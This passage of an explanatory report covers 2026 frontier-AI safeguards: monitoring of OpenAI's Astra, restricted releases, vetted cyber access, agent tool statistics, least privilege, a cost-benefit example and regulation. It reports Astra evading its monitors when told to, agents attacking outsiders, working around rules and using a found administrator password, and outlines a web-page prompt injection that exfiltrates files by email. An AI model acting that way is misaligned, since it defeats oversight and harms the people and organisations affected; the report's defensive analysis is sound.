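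Monitoring is a weaker safeguard for Astra than it was for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall, which matters more than the weaker monitoring as long as it remains true. But weaker monitoring makes it harder to detect if that changes.

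### Restricted release

A developer can release a model to selected organisations instead of to everyone or no one. Anthropic began doing this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

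The partners used it to search for software flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching it.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first, because anyone who broke into a partner's systems could use the model too.

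A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. When its filters detect a risky request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A user whose harmless question triggers the filter gets a slightly worse answer rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can set the filter cautiously.

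Such filters can block legitimate work by security professionals, because testing a client's network looks like attacking it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models. Both companies now vet these users and relax the safeguards for those who pass.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and a Red tier for authorised attacks on a client's systems. According to OpenAI, Red requires separate approval and stronger identity checks. Red members get models specialised for security work and fewer refusals from Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards for Blue members. Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, has had three tiers since October.

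A company can also share what a model produces without giving people access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 for anything else, such as an attack that uses one of the flaws. This seems like a good compromise for small firms, which mostly want repairs. It still carries some risk, because a description of a flaw helps anyone who wants to exploit it, and the service's safety depends on customers scanning only code they own.

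### Unequal protection, rival models and self-assessment

Restricted release protects some people before others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the best security tools available, but only about 200 organisations had them in June.

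The benefits of early access spread well beyond Anthropic's partners. If the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whether or not they could have got the model. Giving access first to organisations whose software millions of others use is therefore much fairer than it would seem from the number of partners. But it does little for a hospital with badly configured servers or software written only for that hospital. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, which also helps mainly with shared software.

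Vetting also can't stop anyone from using another developer's model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can download the model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, a period now at least half over, and might release them without protection against misuse.

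The usual reply is that even a short delay helps. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period "a defender's window". How much the delay helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws, and Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and patching them has become the bottleneck now that models find them so quickly. The delay gives no protection against a flaw that a partner found in April but hasn't fixed by the time an equally capable open model appears, and the list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

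The most serious objection seems to be that companies are judging themselves. OpenAI's leaders decide whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, and a delay costs them money. Outside testers provide some check. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, AISI and private groups attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. But developers choose when to give testers access and what to do about the results. AISI published its Zero Energy results three months after Astra's public release.

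Governments can also make these decisions badly. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. The company couldn't separate them from other users in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that this jailbreak uncovered minor flaws that other public models could also find.

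That account comes from a company with a large stake in the outcome. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government said it feared that hostile actors could get around the safeguards. The government restored access in stages, starting with more than 100 American companies and agencies, and Anthropic promised to give federal testers its future models before release.

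Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants the process to be set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would also address much of the objection to OpenAI's handling of Astra. In both cases, the people deciding had no published test that an outsider could have used to reach the same answer.

A developer can't prevent misaligned action by choosing its users carefully. The testers in last summer's incidents were trusted organisations, but their agents still attacked outsiders.

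### What agents' tools let them do

An agent can act only through its tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied what people were enabling agents to do by collecting 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came from public collections of software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to other programs.

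Stein sorted the tools by what they do. A perception tool reads something, such as a ticket website. A reasoning tool analyses information. An action tool changes something outside the agent, by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Stein identifies five attributes that widen what agents can do and so raise the risk:

| Attribute | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | Reads data | Changes something |
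| Generality | Works with one narrow service | Controls a browser or a whole computer |
| Stakes | Submits feedback | Trades cryptocurrency |
| Breadth of use | A few tasks in one country | Many kinds of task worldwide |
| Authorship | People wrote the tool | An AI coding agent helped to write it |

A company can use impact, generality and stakes to assess a single agent. Breadth is more for regulators to assess, because a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of agents at once. Authorship matters because AI can produce tools faster than people can review them.

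Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or computer. The share of new MCP servers (the small programs that supply the tools) written with help from coding agents also rose, from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Most action tools supported work of medium importance, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. Stein tracked these as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

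These figures count downloads, and a developer may download a payment tool and never use it. A bank's private tools wouldn't be counted. Software work accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the figures are weak evidence about agents in hospitals or shops. Even so, a rise from 27% to 65% is too large to dismiss. Public tools may also give early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their own products.

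### Limiting what an agent can do

Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, means giving a person or program only the permissions that the current job requires. An agent that matches invoices to payments needs permission to read both and to write to one ledger, but not to send money or read last year's staff records. Its permissions should end when the job is finished.

Permissions can also create risks in combination. Suppose an agent can read confidential files, read web pages and send email. An attacker can then put instructions on a web page telling the agent to email the files to a stranger. Removing any one of the three permissions prevents this attack. As Stein points out, an agent is more likely to encounter manipulative instructions on the open web, but it can follow them only if it has tools to act.

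The limits should be in the software that controls the files or the bank account, not only in the agent's instructions. Reminders about scope lost much of their effect on Mythos 5 within a few turns, whereas a software block on a bank account doesn't weaken as the agent works. Passwords left where the agent can find them undo this protection, as happened when an agent found an administrator password in a text file. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI reduced its research systems' permanent permissions. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the keys to its models outside the environment where an agent runs.

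Some actions are important enough that a person should approve them first. Approving every action is impractical, so an owner could reasonably require approval only before the agent pays someone new, deletes records, writes to an outsider or changes its own permissions. The person should see the details of the action itself, such as a payment's amount and receiving account, because the agent's summary may be wrong or dishonest.

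Monitoring can't replace approval when an action is quick and permanent. OpenAI aims for its internal monitors to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't rule out a false alarm in the next 30 minutes, they should pause the work. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes 15 hours, but too slow to stop a payment or a deletion, which takes a second. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

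Whether an action can be reversed helps to decide whether it needs approval. An owner can make many actions reversible by keeping old versions of files, moving deleted records to a holding area for 30 days, or delaying outgoing emails by ten minutes. The agent can then work faster, because fewer of its mistakes are permanent. But leaking a trade secret can't be undone, so read-only access can still cause harm if the agent has any way to send information out.

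A spending limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. An agent with a limit of $100 per payment can spend $50,000 a day by making 500 payments. The limit should include computing costs, and it should apply to all the owner's agents together if they can pass jobs to each other. A spending limit doesn't cap every loss, because an agent can agree to a very bad contract without spending anything.

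### A worked example

Suppose a company wants an agent to look after its customer database. It could let the agent only read the database, let it make changes that a person approves, or let it work unattended. For each access level, the company estimates

net monthly value = benefit − probability of serious harm × loss

All the numbers here are invented. A serious failure would cost the company $2 million.

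| Access | Monthly benefit | Probability of serious harm | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | $20,000 | 0.1% | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| With approval | $60,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Unattended | $100,000 | 3% | $60,000 | $40,000 |

Approved access is best, even though unattended access brings in $40,000 more before expected losses are subtracted. A 3% monthly risk of serious failure adds up to about a 31% chance of at least one in a year.

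Now a stronger model arrives. The benefits rise to $30,000, $80,000 and $160,000, and every probability halves. The company may respond by giving the agent more important systems, so a failure could also cost more. The net values then depend on how much more:

| Access | Probability of serious harm | Net value if the loss is $6 million | Net value if the loss is $18 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 0.05% | $27,000 | $21,000 |
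| With approval | 0.25% | $65,000 | $35,000 |
| Unattended | 1.5% | $70,000 | −$110,000 |

With the new agent, unattended access is narrowly the better option when the potential loss is $6 million. At $18 million it is much worse, even though the new agent is twice as safe as the old one by this measure. The two options break even when the extra benefit equals the extra expected loss, which happens at a potential loss of $1.6 million for the old agent ($40,000 ÷ 2.5%) and $6.4 million for the new one ($80,000 ÷ 1.25%). A better agent therefore justifies more freedom on the same system, but not necessarily on a more important one.

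The company would find it very hard to estimate the probabilities. If an agent works for *n* months without a serious failure, the data rule out a monthly risk above roughly 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that one agent's monthly risk is below 1.5% would take about 200 months, or nearly 17 years. A hundred similar agents could provide the same evidence in two months, so developers and insurers can estimate these risks much better than a single customer can. Simulated tests are faster still, but an agent may behave differently in them.

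An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $18 million shouldn't treat a small chance of that loss as a routine expense. It might reasonably choose approved access even where letting the agent work alone comes out better on average.

### Harm to outsiders and misuse

The company's calculation counts only its own losses. Suppose the $6 million failure also exposes customers' bank details and costs them another $12 million. The total loss is $18 million, so approved access is better for the company and its customers combined, but the company still gains $5,000 a month by leaving the agent unattended. It has no financial reason to choose differently unless customers can sue, a regulator can fine it or its reputation suffers.

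The sum also handles misuse poorly, because its probabilities describe how often the agent goes wrong by itself. A thief who takes over the agent will look for the most damaging thing it can do, and a more reliable agent will do it more reliably. The company can't judge this risk from the accident rate, even if that rate halves.

A fraudster could use the same formula and count the stolen money as the benefit, and the result would favor unattended access. Owners' decisions about what agents may access therefore can't replace developers' decisions about who may use the agents.

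### Laws and official guidance in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has voluntary guidelines for managing the misuse risk of dual-use models, which CSIS describes as taking a marginal-risk approach. CSIS also recommends that government agencies buying advanced AI systems require regular retesting, records of what the systems do, and a new assessment after any material change in performance. The worked example supports reassessing after such a change, since a better model changed the best access level.

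The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over last summer's incidents as soon as that month. The outcome could depend on whether the law covers testing. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption applies. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a finished model but not the tests in which the damage occurred.

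In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded information from both companies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its power is better suited to a company that may have deceived customers by misdescribing its safeguards than to one that ran a reckless test but described it honestly.

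California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices match that law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Publication lets outsiders notice when a company departs from its framework, as with the halt that OpenAI's framework called for, but it doesn't give them a say in the decision.

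Most of these measures concern developers. They offer much less guidance on whether a particular company should let an agent change its customer database. OpenAI has urged governments to go further and require everyone who runs or uses AI models to secure the systems they control.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is closer to the question of access, although it is one company's proposal, not a law. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Several of the agents in last summer's incidents worked around the rules when they met tasks they couldn't complete. Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide its models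 from 2027. Until a developer has trained a model this way and tested it on tasks it can't finish, an owner needs permissions that restrict the model even when it doesn't follow the code.
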